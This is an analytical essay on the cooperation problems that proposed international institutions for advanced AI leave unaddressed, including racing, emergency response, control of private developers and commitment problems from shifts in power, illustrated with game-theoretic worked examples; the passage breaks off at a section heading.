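# Cooperation problems in AI that the proposed international institutions leave unaddressed

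## What are the four proposed institutions, and what is a cooperation problem?

States have long set up international institutions for technologies whose effects cross borders, such as civil aviation and nuclear power. In 2023 policymakers and researchers began to call for similar bodies for advanced artificial intelligence, meaning highly capable, general-purpose AI systems. A single system can write software, help with chemistry research and generate images, and people in many countries can use it over the internet. National law addresses only part of the problem, because the misuse or failure of a model built in one country can harm people in another. Governments also worry that strict rules at home will give rivals abroad an advantage.

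*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes what such institutions might do. Its eleven authors include Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Three worked at Google DeepMind and two had ties to OpenAI, both companies that the proposed institutions would oversee.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" starts with four objectives that international efforts could pursue: spreading beneficial technology, harmonizing regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risk factors, meaning the rivalries that make states reluctant to regulate. It then lists eight functions that might serve these objectives, marks whether each function serves each objective (yes, no or maybe), and sorts the functions into four model institutions.

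| Function | Model institution | Objectives it serves | Objectives it may serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | AI Safety Project | none marked | Safe development and use |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Commission on Frontier AI | Spreading technology; safe development and use | none marked |
| Develop frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | none marked | Spreading technology; safe development and use; geopolitical risk |
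| Distribute and enable access to AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | Spreading technology | Safe development and use; geopolitical risk |
| Set safety norms and standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Harmonizing regulation; safe development and use | none marked |
| Support implementation of standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Harmonizing regulation; safe development and use | none marked |
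| Monitor compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Geopolitical risk | Safe development and use |
| Control inputs (models, computing power, data) | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Geopolitical risk | Safe development and use |

Only two functions get an unqualified yes for geopolitical risk, and both belong to the Governance Organization. In 2023, no international body performed either function for AI. The closest thing to input control that Ho and colleagues cited was American, Japanese and Dutch export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which were aimed at China.

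### The four models

The Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on what advanced AI can do, what dangers it poses and how governments might manage them. Its best-known precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The case for such a body is that experts disagree sharply about AI, and that some dangers may call for joint action before they materialize. The main difficulty is that there was little research on the risks of advanced AI to review, whereas the IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues use for comparison had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. Politics adds to the difficulty, because including members from every region would give the Commission more legitimacy but might make it harder to agree on anything of substance. Ho and colleagues think the aim is worthwhile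 in most circumstances but doubt that a broadly representative Commission could achieve it. They suggest that smaller, less formal panels might keep up better with the technology.

The Advanced AI Governance Organization has a wider remit. It would set international safety standards, help countries implement them and possibly check that they do. The least intrusive check would be for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, examine whether countries have adopted adequate regulations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) goes further and inspects nuclear facilities, and an AI body that followed its model would look for large data centers and inspect them.

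Ho and colleagues concede that standard-setting is slow compared with AI development, but participation is a harder problem. A standard has no effect in a country that declines to adopt it, and the countries with the most advanced AI companies matter most. To encourage participation, they suggest that members might get access to AI models or computing power that outsiders do not, or might refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification. For agreements with higher stakes, comparable to arms control, they expect states to fear that others will cheat secretly and that inspectors will steal their secrets. They add that talks on verification (how parties check that others keep an agreement) are always fraught and often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

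The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or builds advanced AI systems and makes them available to societies that the market serves badly. It has two models, which suit different purposes. One is Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries, and a Collaborative like it would be a development agency. The other is the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel under international control. A Collaborative like the fuel bank would hold a powerful technology in trust and could offer access as a reward for accepting rules, such as limits on military AI. Ho and colleagues call this second purpose more speculative, and add that a well-equipped neutral coalition might lower the stakes of a race by making it less harmful to fall behind.

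The most useful systems are also the most dangerous to share. A general-purpose model that can find and repair security flaws in a power grid can also help someone attack one. Sharing AI to promote development has another weakness, since many poor countries lack the education, infrastructure and local firms to use AI even when they can get it. The paper leaves open whether the Collaborative would be a good way to spend development money.

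The AI Safety Project would be a large research collaboration modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to advanced models to help make AI reliable and hard to misuse. Private firms may spend too little on safety research because it benefits everyone, including those who do not pay for it. But the Project would need the companies' models, and a company that opens its models to outsiders risks losing its most valuable property. Some work, such as designing tests for dangerous capabilities, requires only querying a model. Research into a model's inner workings requires its weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with access could copy. The Project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they may do the most good.

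All four institutions are idealized models. Existing or new organizations could take on their roles, and some bodies founded since 2023 resemble one of them. The paper doesn't claim that its list of functions is complete or that its grouping is the best. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), a summary for general readers, also warns against relying on the precedents, because AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. Omissions from the four models therefore don't refute the paper, but they matter to anyone who treats the models as a complete plan.

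### Why states fail to cooperate when all would gain

A cooperation problem arises when states would all gain from acting together but their separate incentives, or a lack of information, prevent it. These problems come in several types, and an institution that solves one type may not help with another.

The mildest kind of cooperation problem is the coordination problem. For example, drivers need to agree on which side of the road to use. Either side works, and once everyone keeps to the right, no driver gains by moving to the left. States face the same problem when they set technical standards. They may disagree over which standard to pick, especially if their industries have already invested in one, but once they choose, they have little reason to break the agreement.

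In an assurance problem, each party prefers to cooperate, but only if it is confident that the others will. A run on a sound bank is an example. All depositors do better if they leave their money in, but a depositor who expects the others to withdraw should hurry to withdraw too. Fear alone can therefore make the bank fail, even if no depositor is greedy or dishonest.

In an enforcement problem, each party gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. With fishing quotas, for example, every crew benefits if the fish stock survives, but each crew benefits even more if it overfishes while the others keep to their limits. Game theorists call the two-player version the Prisoner's Dilemma.

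A small change in the payoffs separates assurance from enforcement. Suppose two states have an agreement, and score each outcome from the standpoint of one of them:

| What happens | Assurance problem | Enforcement problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 4 | 3 |
| This state breaks it, the other keeps it | 3 | 4 |
| Both break it | 1 | 1 |
| This state keeps it, the other breaks it | 0 | 0 |

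Let *p* be this state's estimate of the chance that the other will keep the agreement. In the assurance problem, keeping it is worth 4*p* on average, and breaking it is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Keeping the agreement is the better choice whenever *p* exceeds one half, so better information about the other side can be enough to make the state keep it. In the enforcement problem, breaking the agreement is the better choice at every value of *p*, because it is worth one point more whatever the other side does.

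The prospect of meeting again can help. Suppose the enforcement game repeats without end, and one breach ends cooperation for good. A state that keeps the agreement earns 3 in every round. A state that breaks it earns 4 once and 1 in every round after that. Let *d*, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 1/3. If the reward for a successful breach rises from 4 to 10, the threshold rises to 7/9, so only a patient state will keep the agreement.

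*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) uses this threshold to measure how severe an enforcement problem is. Its extreme case is arms control where a first strike can paralyze the opponent. Enforcing an agreement then matters far more than the exact arms levels it permits, because a paralyzed victim cannot retaliate, and the threat of later punishment no longer deters either side from cheating.

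A commitment problem arises when a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later have both the power and the incentive to break it. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland, including islands in the Gulf of Finland, for the defense of Leningrad. Finnish leaders feared that concessions would make it easier for the Soviet Union to demand more, and no Soviet assurance could remove that fear. They refused, and the Winter War followed. In the fishing case, the temptation exists from the first day and the boats can retaliate against one another for as long as they fish, but Finland's concessions would themselves have weakened its means of holding the Soviet Union to its word.

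### Missing information and missing promises

The Finnish case comes from *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), in which the political scientist Fearon tries to explain why states fight when fighting is so wasteful. Some invented numbers illustrate the puzzle. Two states dispute a territory worth 100. The stronger has an 80% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state can therefore expect 80 − 10 = 70 from war, and the weaker 20 − 10 = 10. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than war would.

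Fearon identifies two mechanisms that can keep rational leaders from reaching such a bargain. The first is private information. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does, and has reason to exaggerate them to get a better deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, for example, private information about military strength contributed to miscalculation. The second is the commitment problem, in which both sides may see the same bargain and prefer it to war, but at least one cannot credibly promise to uphold it.

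These obstacles call for different remedies. Where states lack information, an institution can supply it through inspections, shared data or a joint scientific assessment. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of the law merchant, a system of commercial justice in which a central figure recorded how traders had behaved, so that a merchant could check on a stranger before dealing with him. Conditions of entry can also reveal a state's intentions. The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires applicants to change their domestic rules to match its own before they join, and a state that means to cheat will usually find those changes too burdensome.

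Inspectors can verify that a state is keeping its promise today, but not that it will do so in three years, when its position has improved. Even sincere leaders may be unable to bind their successors or predict how they themselves will act when tempted to break the promise. A remedy has to change the state's later incentives. It might make the state forfeit something if it breaks its word, give a third party the means to punish a breach, or keep the balance of power from shifting so far. Formal treaties help a little, because the collapse of a public agreement damages reputations even when outsiders cannot tell who was at fault. Inspection also has some value if it warns the other parties early enough to respond.

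### Fitting the institution to the problem

Koremenos and colleagues base their theory of rational design on the idea that different problems should lead to different institutions. They argue that states create institutions deliberately to further their own goals, and shape five features to fit the problem they face: membership (who belongs), scope (which issues the institution covers), centralization (whether a single body performs the important tasks), control (how members make decisions, chiefly by voting) and flexibility (how the rules adapt to new circumstances). Duncan Snidal, one of the theory's three authors, also co-wrote the 2023 paper on AI.

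The theory consists of 16 conjectures, each linking one feature of a problem to one feature of an institution's design. One is that membership becomes more restrictive as the enforcement problem becomes more severe, because cheating is harder to deter in a large group. If three states have a treaty and one breaks it, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish the offender. A small club that reserves the benefits for its members gives each of them a reason to contribute its share.

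Another conjecture is that centralization increases with uncertainty about behavior. States that cannot see clearly what others are doing may punish an innocent partner or overlook a guilty one. A central body can collect and interpret the evidence. Under WTO rules, a state must get authorization before retaliating against a trade violation, so other members are unlikely to mistake its response for a new one.

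The conjectures can conflict. When states disagree mainly over who gets what, membership should be wider under the theory, because more members make more trades possible. If the problem also involves cheating, there are reasons for both a small and a large membership. Koremenos and colleagues suggest keeping the membership small and adding issues on which the losers can be compensated. The AI proposals face a similar tension. Ho and colleagues observe that a governance club of aligned countries would decide faster but might find it harder to enlist other countries later.

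The theory assumes that states value future gains enough to sustain cooperation, and it explicitly excludes crises in which immediate incentives outweigh longer-term ones. These assumptions are reasonable for trade or fisheries, but they could fail for AI if one side might gain a decisive lead or if an emergency left governments only hours to respond.

Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, objects that the theory gives too little weight to states' interests and power and to existing institutions. He argues that enforcement problems themselves result from who has power and what they want, so a theory that starts with the problem leaves out its causes. Koremenos and colleagues had maintained that considerations of power were compatible with their framework, and that it was not clear why power should vary with the problems they studied. Duffield answers that it clearly can,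 because power affects how much a state loses when it cooperates and its partner does not. He also finds the evidence thin. The project's case studies examined nine of the 16 conjectures in two cases or fewer, and only one of the other seven received consistent support.

*Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (2003), the project's reply to Duffield, defends the narrow scope as deliberate. The project aimed to study explicit, observable arrangements and a few specific features of them. The paper also argues that a shared theory makes a small set of case studies more informative than their number suggests. This is a fair defense of a research program, but it does not answer the point about power. In AI, a few states hold most of the relevant capabilities, and an advance in the technology could change both what they want and what they can take.

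## Which cooperation problems do the four institutions leave out?

Four cooperation problems are especially relevant to AI. A state that gains a decisive lead may break promises it made earlier. Leading states may race, each neglecting safety for fear of falling behind. An AI emergency may spread across borders before governments agree on a response. And private companies build most of the leading systems, although only states sign treaties.

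Whether the four model institutions address these problems depends on what counts as addressing them. A scientific panel might publish a chapter on racing without giving any government a reason to act differently. A stricter test sets three conditions:

- **Objective:** the designers of the institution name the problem as something it should solve.
- **Function:** the institution does something that changes the incentives behind the problem or, where governments mainly lack information, supplies that information.
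- **Reach:** its rules or benefits extend to the states or companies that cause the problem.

An institution can influence states that are not full members. Ho and colleagues point out that many such states still adopt the Financial Action Task Force's rules against money laundering because they see those rules as in their own interest.

An institution gets a "yes" if it meets all three conditions. It gets a "partly" if its relevant function covers only part of the problem, or if it has a relevant function but falls short on objective or reach. It gets a "no" if it has no relevant function, whatever its stated aims.

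### How the 2023 paper rates its own proposals

Of the four objectives in the 2023 paper, managing geopolitical risk factors is the closest to the problems of power shifts and racing. Ho and colleagues mark only compliance monitoring and input control "Yes" for this objective. They mark the Collaborative's two functions "Maybe" and the other four functions "No". By their account, then, neither the Commission nor the Safety Project would do anything directly about geopolitical rivalry, and nor would a Governance Organization that only set standards and helped countries apply them.

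These marks are a rough guide. A "Yes" means that a function could serve an objective, but not necessarily that any institution could carry it out. The objective is also broad enough to cover both a race between states and the later abuse of a lead, so a single mark doesn't show which of these problems the function could address.

The paper's discussion makes both "Yes" marks look weaker. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring to be "highly difficult" across major geopolitical divides, where a race would do the most damage. They are more hopeful about smaller-scale competition, and add that the major powers could share an interest in safe systems. Their table assigns input control to the Governance Organization, but their description of that organization covers only standards, implementation support and monitoring. Elsewhere they suggest that controlling inputs could keep dangerous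 capabilities from spreading and make monitoring easier, but preventing that spread would not limit the states that already have them.

Ho and colleagues devote one paragraph to arms control treaties and similar high-stakes agreements that would limit the leading states themselves, calling them a "more distant case". They suggest that the computing power advanced AI requires may make major projects easier to track, and that automated monitoring might inspect training runs without exposing secrets. Both ideas would help establish whether a state is cheating now. The paragraph does not cover a state that keeps the agreement for years and then becomes strong enough to abandon it.

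Emergency response is not among the eight functions. The closest mention is a footnote that lists accident response as a possible research topic for the Safety Project. Ho and colleagues also suggest that the Collaborative could use its AI protectively, for example to fix security flaws in critical infrastructure or identify failures in systems already in use.

### The four institutions against the four problems

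The table below applies the test to each institution on its own.

| Problem | Commission | Governance Organization | Collaborative | Safety Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises undone by power shifts | No. A shared forecast may show that a shift is coming, but it does not bind the state that gains. | Partly. Input control could slow a shift, but this is not its stated purpose and leading states may stay out. | Partly. Wider access to strong systems could make a lead less decisive, but the leader need not join. | No. Reliable AI is just as useful to a state that breaks its word. |
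| Racing among leading states | No. It can report on dangers, but not on whether rivals are holding back. | Partly. Monitoring and import restrictions could make lax rules less rewarding, if the leading states take part. | Partly. A strong neutral coalition could make it less harmful to fall behind, but the leaders could go on racing. | No. Safety research gives no state a reason to slow down. |
| Coordination in an emergency | No. It writes assessments and has no role once an incident begins. | No. It sets rules in advance and checks compliance, with no stated role in warning or response. | Partly. Its systems could detect failures and repair weaknesses, but it would not coordinate governments. | No. It could study accident response but would not take part in it. |
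| Control of private developers | No. Companies could ignore its findings. | Partly. Standards, audits and licenses could bind companies whose home states adopt them. | No. It buys from companies or funds them, and they can refuse its terms. | No. It needs the companies' consent to study their models. |

No institution receives a full "yes" on any problem, and only the Governance Organization and the Collaborative receive a "partly", six in total. Ho and colleagues similarly write in their conclusion that these two might sometimes counteract the geopolitical factors that worsen AI risks, though they call this speculative.

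The requirement of a stated objective is the easiest part of the test to dispute, since an institution can help with a problem its founders never mentioned. Dropping this requirement would change little, because each "partly" rating also reflects a limit in the institution's function or reach.

Of the four institutions, the Governance Organization comes closest to covering private developers. Ho and colleagues want international standards to help both developers and regulators, and they include audits and licenses under monitoring. If other countries refused AI imports from uncertified states, a company whose government stayed out would lose foreign customers and have reason to lobby for joining. This pressure would be weaker on a company with a large home market or on a state that values military advantage more than exports.

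The Commission's "no" on racing is more debatable. If its findings convinced governments that an unsafe system would endanger the country that built it as much as any other, winning the race would look less attractive, and states might prefer mutual restraint. But each state would still need to know whether its rivals had stopped racing, and the Commission would have no way to tell it.

Safety research could also make a race more dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Stafford and colleagues (2022) model technology races and find that investment in safety can increase risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This result comes from a model, so it is a reason for caution about the Safety Project but not evidence that safety research has had this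 effect.

The institutions might address some of these problems better if they worked together. The Collaborative could offer access to advanced AI systems as a reward for accepting rules, and the Governance Organization could check that members followed them. The offer would be most valuable to countries that cannot build such systems themselves. A state that already has the best AI would gain least from it, yet its restraint matters most to the others. The Collaborative might also have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, which would protect the technology but leave those states outside the agreement.

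### Proposals beyond the four models

Ho and colleagues call their taxonomy non-exhaustive, so a "no" in the table doesn't necessarily mean that other researchers have overlooked the problem. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), includes proposals that cover some of these problems. It sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models, and Ho and colleagues' four institutions appear under five of them.

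| Model in the review | What such an institution does | Counterpart among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts know about an issue | Commission |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps states agree on a response and sets informal norms | None listed |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and helps states apply them | Governance Organization |
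| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevents the production, spread or irresponsible use of a dangerous technology | Governance Organization |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Gives early warning, coordinates responses and steadies relations between states | None listed |
| International joint research | Pools resources to solve a common problem | Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Shares a technology with those who lack it | Collaborative |

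None of the four institutions corresponds to norm-setting, but this matters little because the Governance Organization would set norms as part of its work. None corresponds to emergency response either, which confirms the reading of the eight functions.

Enforcement proposals are especially common, and several go well beyond the Governance Organization. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy propose a global watchdog that could halt unlawful attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities across most tasks. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international agency to approve training runs above a certain size. Nindler suggests that the UN Security Council could back an enforcement agency with force in extreme cases. But the United States and China can each veto action by the Council, so the threat would be of little use against either.

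Other proposals deal with private developers more directly. Trager and colleagues propose an international body that would certify countries. Its members would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries and against supply chains that use AI from them. Chowdhury proposes an independent body, funded by AI companies, whose decisions would bind those companies and could stop the use of a model. Trager and Chowdhury also co-wrote the 2023 paper, with nine others, and its proposed Governance Organization is more cautious than either of these proposals.

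Maas and Villalobos include plans to address racing by giving a single multinational developer a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Hatz adds two later strategies for addressing rivalry between states. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the threat of sabotage deters a bid for dominance. "Chips for Peace" would restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that refuse to take part. Hatz selected works that draw on nuclear history, so her review probably gives security proposals more prominence than they have in the wider literature.

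Far fewer proposals focus on emergency response. Maas and Villalobos describe only two under that heading. One is an observatory that would help countries prepare for the effects of new technologies. The other is Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board, which would work with national regulators to preserve stability as AI changes quickly. But some proposals elsewhere in their review also include emergency functions. Chesterman's enforcement agency would give early notice of emergencies, Gutierrez would have an AI body issue warnings modelled on Interpol's "red notices", and Mulgan and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents.

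Precedents include the power of the World Health Organization (WHO) to declare an international health emergency and the IAEA's 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Ho and colleagues use the IAEA as a model for inspections and for holding dangerous technology in trust, but not for accident notification.

A proposal is weak evidence that a problem has a solution. Maas and Villalobos find that most proposals are vague and do not work out the features an institution would need. Enforcement bodies can also take decades to acquire their powers. The IAEA was founded in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and took a leading role in non-proliferation after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It did not gain much stronger verification powers until 1997.

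The works that Hatz reviews raise further doubts about an "IAEA for AI". The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and private firms play a larger part in AI. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

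### The UN advisory body's lists

The UN AI Advisory Body, in its *Interim Report* (2023), came closer than Ho and colleagues to covering emergencies. One of the seven functions it proposed was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response. It suggested that reporting could follow IAEA practice on nuclear safety and WHO practice on disease surveillance.

The interim report also divides the work into 15 subfunctions and estimates how long each would take to set up. Scientific assessment would take 6 to 12 months. Enforcement, monitoring and verification, and "stabilization and response" would each take 36 months. Stabilization and response would include a shared emergency response capacity and "off-switches", though the description does not specify who could use them.

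Under "enforcement", the UN AI Advisory Body lists mutual reassurance, information sharing, dispute resolution and liability schemes. Reassurance could help states that would cooperate if they trusted the others, and liability could give companies a reason to take more care. The list includes no sanctions against a state that gains by cheating. The body also wanted to prevent geopolitical competition from driving irresponsible AI, but none of its 15 subfunctions would itself limit what the leading states build. The closest is negotiating norms, which could in principle lead to a treaty.

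*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's advisory body, restated the body's list of functions under shorter headings. Consultations had largely confirmed the need for these functions, but the feedback was more skeptical about the "harder" ones, including verification, enforcement and emergency response. According to this feedback, the harder functions would first require treaty obligations, and nobody had yet made the case for building them into institutions that govern AI as a technology.

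The UN report's recommendations are modest: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a capacity development network, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Most of these resemble the Commission, the standard-setting side of the Governance Organization or the development side of the Collaborative. None is a dedicated body for enforcement or emergency response. Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the advisory body, said it had stopped short of recommending a new UN agency, according to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*. The final report does allow for an eventual agency that might base monitoring and verification on formal safety standards.

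The advisory body was also concerned that many countries are left out of AI governance. It examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were parties to all of them, while 118 were parties to none. Wider membership would give more people a say in rules that affect them. It would do less to address a race among a few states. The theory of rational design suggests that severe enforcement problems call for a smaller membership.

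### Which gaps are wider?

The four models lack an emergency function, but other researchers and the UN body have proposed ways to add one. These proposals are few and leave much unsettled, including who would have authority during a crisis. The Governance Organization already covers part of two other problems, racing and the control of private developers, and other proposals go further on both. It is uncertain how far those proposals would reach, because they depend on the cooperation of the states where the leading developers are based, or on some way to pressure those states.

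The largest gap is in dealing with shifts in power between states. None of the eight functions in the 2023 paper, the seven models in the literature review or the 15 UN subfunctions has the stated purpose of holding a state to its promises after it has become stronger. A monopoly on advanced AI or a credible threat of sabotage might prevent any state from gaining such a lead, but either would have to be in place before a state gained the lead.

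The technology-sharing bargain that Stafford and Trager propose shows why the gap matters. A leading state would share its AI, or the wealth from it, and states far behind would agree not to race. Both sides could gain when they made the deal, but once the weaker states had given up their own programs, they would have little means to make the leader keep sharing. Third parties can sometimes help uphold such promises, for example through military alliances with security guarantees or through international courts. Maas and Villalobos list both among the institutions that people rarely propose for AI, though they also report Nemitz's suggestion of an AI treaty enforced by an international court.

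## Why can a state not promise to forgo the use of a future AI lead?

A state that expects to lead in AI has good reason to reassure its rivals, because rivals who fear that lead may try to stop the state while they still can. The state could promise to leave them alone or to share the wealth from AI, but any such promise faces the commitment problem, because the state will be much stronger when the time comes to keep it.

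Europe's great powers faced a similar problem in 1914. German leaders saw Russia's military power growing and feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and destabilize Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Fearon writes that Russia might in principle have wanted to head off an attack by promising not to push that far, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy whatever its motives, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

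Fearon argues that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of enough oil would have given it great bargaining leverage.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) states a general condition: bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the benefits after each side has received as much as it could get by force. The paper finds this condition behind preventive wars (attacks meant to stop a rival from growing stronger), first strikes and disputes over strategic territory, and in models of coups and long civil wars.

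### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, and advances in AI are about to make one of them stronger. The declining state can act, by war, sabotage or cutting off supplies, to lock in a fixed share of the benefit permanently. It secures a share *p*₁ if it acts now and *p*₂ if it acts next period. Acting reduces its payoff by *c* in every period from then on. As before, *d* is the discount factor.

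If the declining state acts now, it receives *p*₁ − *c* in every period, which is worth (*p*₁ − *c*)/(1 − *d*) in total.

If the other state waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole benefit, 1, in the current period. From the next period on, the rising state will offer just enough to keep it from acting, *p*₂ − *c* per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *d*(*p*₂ − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

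Acting is the better choice when

*p*₁ − *d*·*p*₂ > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*).

This is Fearon's condition for preventive war, rewritten from the declining state's side and with the cost of fighting spread over time. The table uses the illustrative values *d* = 0.9, *c* = 0.1 and *p*₁ = 0.5.

| Share the declining state could secure next period | Value of acting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
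|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.0 | 4.15 | The bargain holds |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 1.9 | The declining state acts |

Even after the larger fall, a deal could in principle prevent a fight. If the rising state handed over the whole benefit now and a third of it in every later period, the declining state would get 4.0 and have no reason to act. The rising state would also benefit, by avoiding the cost of a fight. But after the shift, it would need to give the declining state only 0.1 per period to prevent one. Breaking the promise would then gain it about 0.23 per period, or 2.33 in total, and both states can work this out in advance.

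If the same fall, from 0.5 to 0.2, happens in six steps of 0.05, the rising state has to give the declining state 0.85 of the benefit in the first period to keep it from acting, then 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, and 0.10 in every period after that. The rising state can provide each share because it is less than the whole benefit, and each is due while the declining state could still act if it did not receive it. With the sudden fall, the rising state would have to give 3.1 in the first period, more than three times the whole benefit for that period. The declining state ends up just as weak either way, but the slow decline leaves time to compensate it.

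The example assumes that the rising state will drive the hardest possible bargain once it is strong. Powell's condition assumes only that the stronger state will never accept less than it could get by fighting, so it can credibly promise to give up anything above that amount. If each side loses 0.1 per period by fighting, the most that the declining state can get by waiting rises from 1.9 to 3.7. That is still less than 4.0, so the sudden fall breaks the bargain under either assumption. A fall to 0.25 would break it only under the example's assumption.

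This difference affects whether raising the cost of attacking can help keep the peace. Doubling the cost of fighting from 0.1 to 0.2 would preserve the bargain under Powell's assumption but not under the harsher one, where the stronger state would exploit the other side's higher costs by offering it even less.

### Why better information is not enough

Inspections and scientific assessments would not save the bargain in the example, because both states already know every number in it. The weaker state would still expect only 0.1 per period after the shift.

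A shared scientific assessment could even make matters worse. A government that doubts AI will change the balance of power has a reason to wait, and a convincing report from an international commission could remove that doubt. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a similar dilemma in research by the American policy research organization RAND on preventive attack. In *Import AI 430*, he reads it as implying that the race for advanced AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Telling policymakers what AI could do may therefore be dangerous, but so is keeping quiet and hoping that the machines will bring stability when they arrive. Clark notes that most people would call it crazy not to inform leaders, but he does not think this settles the matter.

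Powell's account of the 1930s shows how learning more about an opponent can lead to war. British officials were deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims, and for years they made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than accommodate. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle to a settlement, learning what Hitler wanted would have made one easier to reach.

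*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sacrifices are usually evidence of good intentions because only a sincere state would make them, but Patell and Guest argue that this does not hold when a state could gain overwhelming dominance. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from being left alone until it is strong, so it would sacrifice at least as much to look harmless.

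Public pledges have a different weakness, which is that breaking them may go unpunished. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments can punish a breach only while the United States still needs something from them. Patell and Guest add the "type shift problem", the chance that a state's intentions change after it makes an honest promise. Motives never change in Fearon's model, so this problem adds to the difficulty he describes.

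Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic conditions than about the hardest case. A rival may doubt that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would want to abuse it. Reassurance then only has to reduce the rival's fear enough that attacking no longer seems worthwhile. Some of the measures they suggest are modest, such as regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. They expect no single measure to be enough but think several together might be.

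### Slowing the shift

Inspections are more useful when power shifts slowly, because the other states still have most of their strength when they learn that one of them has jumped ahead.

Fearon points out that a rising state can even have an incentive to give away or restrict the sources of its new strength, since doing so may save it from attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one power gained territory, it was expected to let the others make matching gains, which reduced their motive for preventive war.

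With AI, states might slow the shift by agreeing to limit how fast they increase the computing power they use for training, or to limit military uses of new systems. The Governance Organization's input controls could support such limits. Patell and Guest describe a proposal by Aarne and Petrie to build the limits into chips, so that no country's AI would gain threatening capabilities even if that country could otherwise pull far ahead. The hardware might take several years to develop.

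Rivals would also have to be sure that no hidden data center was training a more capable system, which could require them to track large amounts of computing power inside the leading state. A limit on dangerous capabilities has another gap, because a system with no military skills might still help scientists invent a decisive weapon. A limit broad enough to prevent this would also rule out much useful research.

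States can pace planned projects but not unexpected breakthroughs. In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon showed that bargaining over territory need not end in war if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. A sudden jump in power, as when a state gains a mountain pass, can make war rational. Powell adds that a small jump does not do so if fighting destroys a fixed fraction of what the states are fighting over. Occasional unexpected breakthroughs in AI would therefore be tolerable if the shifts in power they caused were small compared with the damage from a conflict.

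The weaker state can also reduce the shift by protecting what it could still secure later. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something similar for the United States, which would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whichever country is ahead. In the worked example, this raises *p*₂ without requiring a promise from the rival.

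### An outside guarantor

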